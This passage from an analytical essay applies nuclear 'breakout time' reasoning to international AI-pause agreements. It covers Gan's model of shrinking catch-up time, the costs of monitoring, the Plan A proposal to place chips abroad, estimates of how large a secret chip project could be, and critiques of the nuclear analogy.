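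Not counting preparation, breakout time is the work remaining divided by the speed of work. Enriching uranium reduces the work remaining, while improving an AI model both reduces it and raises the speed. Iran could raise its speed only by installing more or better centrifuges, which inspectors could count, but a developer with a more capable model might speed up its research without installing anything.

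Gan's model illustrates how large this effect could be. It covers the period from AI that can do machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that research on the same chips goes ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them, partly because computing capacity also grows. A limit set at the halfway point would therefore leave a violator with the leader's resources only about three months from the end. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% created the same difficulty, since a limit close to the danger leaves very little time even if the remaining distance looks large.

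### Why the time shrinks during a pause

Gan studies a pause between two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but carry on with safety research. The leader needs to know how much time it would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap between them each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. At first it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stood still, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, although it started only six months behind.

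A simplified version, in which the follower's own research goes at a steady speed, shows why:

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here, u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress, and catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. If u is close to zero, catching up takes about as long as the original lead, so a rival that depends little on diffusion leaves less time to respond.

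The gap stays the same during the pause, but the number of chips grows. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of capacity. After a year, a secret programme would have four times the capacity and could do its own research twice as fast. Diffusion would not speed up, so the catch-up time would fall by less than half.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time |
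|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

It is as if the Iran deal had frozen Iran's uranium stock but let the country keep adding centrifuges. A fixed time limit for inspectors to detect a secret advance would eventually be too long. Detection within ten months would be soon enough for an advance that began at the start of the pause, but too late for one that began a year into it.

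### When cooperation stops paying

Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement as breakout time shrank. Each country scores 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, both countries race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

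The chance of catching a cheat depends on how intensively inspectors look and how long they have:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m × w)

In this formula, m is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret advance, and w is the catch-up time in months. To reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept monitoring only if the cost is no more than 1.5. Gan sets the cost at 27 × m, which limits m to about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives a minimum catch-up time of 6.89 months.

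The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the agreement, and both would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum catch-up time would be 3.45 months and the agreement would last at least until month 31.8. The model does not show it failing even then, because a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's 36-month pause ended.

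In the model, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Governments that feared a catastrophe would probably want better odds. With the same spending on monitoring, Gan's formula gives a 74% chance of detection for a breakout time of two years and 86% for three. Gan's seven months may be enough to deter a government that weighs the risks, but stopping one that has already decided to cheat requires a longer breakout time. This difference in purpose explains much of the gap between Gan's figure and the LessWrong essay's two to three years.

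### How much depends on the assumptions

All these dates are illustrative, and they change a lot when the assumptions change. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month stretch at full speed come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring for the example and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values behind them.

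| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | at least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader takes two months to restart its own work | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader and copies nothing | never starts |

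The last row matters because the countries most likely to need an agreement may be close rivals. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is below the minimum of 6.89 months but above the 3.45-month minimum that cheaper monitoring would allow. For such rivals, whether an agreement is possible could depend on the cost of monitoring.

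In the model, being overtaken is also a serious loss in itself. In the main example, a leader that waited out the full three years while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only reaching that point first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. Gan's result therefore applies to cases where a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because a country could use it before its rival recovered.

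The direction of the result is more certain than the dates. If chips accumulate while models stay frozen, a violator could advance faster with each month that passes before it breaks the agreement. An agreement could prevent this by limiting chip production as well as training, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

### Plan A and the two ways a deal can fail

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach to chips. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan, published in July 2026, would slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare their chips, let inspectors audit the data centres used for training, and make AI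 research public.

By Gan's formula, breakout time shrinks during a pause if computing capacity keeps growing. Suppose two equal rivals pause when a decisive breakout would take 12 months. If capacity doubled every six months, a decisive breakout at the end of a five-year pause would take only about 16 days. That growth would multiply capacity about a thousandfold, which may not be realistic. But even if capacity doubled only once a year, the breakout time would fall to about two and a half months.

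Plan A would still let countries build more chips, because inspectors can guard chips more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading. Extra chips would also allow developers to use safer methods that need more computing. Plan A acknowledges that the same chips would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous if the deal collapsed.

They therefore treat an open breakdown of the deal separately from a secret project that overtakes it. One author, using a colleague's estimate, puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years at about 50%. The same author gives about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on course to do so. Both figures are personal judgements about an arrangement nobody has tried. They suggest that an agreement needs a plan for open failure at least as much as it needs good ways to detect secret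 projects.

To prepare for the agreement openly breaking down, the proposal would put new chips where their owner could not defend them. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Both would then have only a smaller stock of chips that they had agreed on in advance. This would lengthen breakout time when both countries were most likely to race. Iran's shipment of LEU to Russia in 2015 had a similar effect, because Iran could not quickly use the uranium after it left the country.

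A country that leaves openly also warns the others, so they don't have to detect its exit themselves. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that members could extend by two years, and that a country could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The US–Soviet missile treaty START required six months' notice, and its successor New START required three. Notice helps only if the departing country follows the rules until the notice period ends. Finke assumes that a great power would keep to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation, which might not be enough reason if it thought a rival was about to pull ahead.

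### How large could a secret project be?

Inspectors would start by finding the existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could track down 98.5%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia would lead to many of the others. The missing 1.5% of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips would be about 300,000, though a secret project would have to gather them before it could use them.

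The Plan A author who gave the 20% estimate cites a colleague's median estimate that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing capacity, and thinks an American one could probably divert a similar share. That would be about 100,000 of today's chips. If they were H100s, they could do as much computation in about five months as was used to train Grok 4. If the world's stock grew tenfold, 0.5% would be a million chips. As the stock grew, inspectors would have to account for a larger percentage of it each year to keep secret projects the same size.

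Public research would help such a project. The same author estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of all progress if research were fully open, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Openness therefore shortens breakout time somewhat, but it would also let outsiders see how developers train their models and object to dangerous methods earlier.

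### Who decides that a breakout has begun?

An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying the chips. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that could keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten each other and bargain until they agree. The critique also compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. Evidence of a dangerous AI advance would probably come from experts who disagree. A government might also destroy the chips for unrelated reasons, for instance because its rival's economy depended on them more.

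A Plan A author replied that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The author argued that even without one, open research and the threat of destroying chips would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

That may be true, but the objection still matters because breakout time has to be long enough to confirm a finding and decide how to respond. At Fordow in 2023, inspectors took 41 days to settle the most urgent question, even though they could do so by measuring the uranium in a cylinder. No measurement can settle whether a new training method is dangerous. The parties to an agreement could save time by deciding in advance which findings would trigger a response, such as a training run above a fixed size, even if some of those findings turned out to be harmless.

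### Where the comparison with uranium is weakest

A breakout estimate needs an end point. The IAEA's significant quantity is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives analysts a common figure to calculate with. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the choice of end point can decide whether an agreement looks possible. For equal rivals, Gan finds that an agreement could never start if a six-month lead were decisive. If a nine-month lead were needed, the agreement would hold until month 5.7, and if an 18-month lead were needed, it would hold until month 22.8.

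Negotiators could instead limit training computation, which inspectors can at least try to measure. But Finke points out that such a limit would not pause AI development, since developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, training that would take a violator three years at the start of the agreement would take one year if begun a year later, and four months if begun two years later. Centrifuges also improve, but the separative work needed for a weapon's worth of uranium does not fall in this way. Restrictions on AI research could slow the fall in computing needs, but research is harder to monitor than chips.

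Existing stocks of AI chips and models are also harder to remove than stocks of uranium. Iran gave up most of its LEU without shutting down its power reactor, but businesses use AI chips every day, so taking them away would cost far more. Deleting models is hard to verify. Inspectors can weigh uranium as it leaves a country, but they cannot easily prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model, which might fit on a single hard drive.

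The supply of new chips is easier to control than the supply of new centrifuges. According to the LessWrong essay, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. It produces only about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. By contrast, several countries can make the special materials for centrifuges. Controlling the supply of new chips could slow the growth in computing that shortens breakout time in Gan's model, though it would not remove existing chips.

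### Is the nuclear model the wrong one?

Some critics think these differences make the comparison a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, while the most important use of nuclear technology has been weapons. It also argues that governments cannot withhold any input to AI the way they can withhold enriched uranium and plutonium. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite export controls, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. The commentary favours relying on standards bodies and sector regulators, such as those for medicines and civil aviation.

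The commentary's third argument is that there may be no moment at which a violator of an AI agreement has "broken out". A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The commentary accepts that superintelligence might create a breakout moment, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven.

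The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI is less sharp than this suggests. Iran made its own enriched uranium despite decades of controls, so states cannot be fully denied nuclear inputs either. Analysts also disagree about how much a state gains from one untested weapon. But if AI's value does rise gradually, a single breakout time would be misleadingly precise. Negotiators would need separate estimates for several levels of AI capability, and a violator might gain a useful advantage well before reaching the highest.

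Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, defends a narrower use of the comparison, considering only whether states could check each other's compliance with rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than ones nuclear inspectors have already handled. For example, states have let inspectors work close to secret centrifuge designs. Baker also roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

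This answers part of the criticism. A technology can have many civilian uses and still depend on a few large facilities that inspectors can visit, as nuclear power does. But Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. It also does not cover algorithms or data, which are harder to track. Baker notes that AI has no obvious counterpart to the uranium particles that can reveal enrichment.

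In Baker's history of nuclear inspections, the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, but each replaced a weaker one. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors and similar sites, and expanded in the 1960s to other declared facilities. The agency gained much stronger powers to look for secret sites only after 1991, when the Gulf War revealed that Iraq had come close to a bomb, partly by working in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can strengthen quickly. If Gan is right that the available time shrinks during a pause, governments would have far less time to strengthen it than the roughly thirty years the IAEA took.
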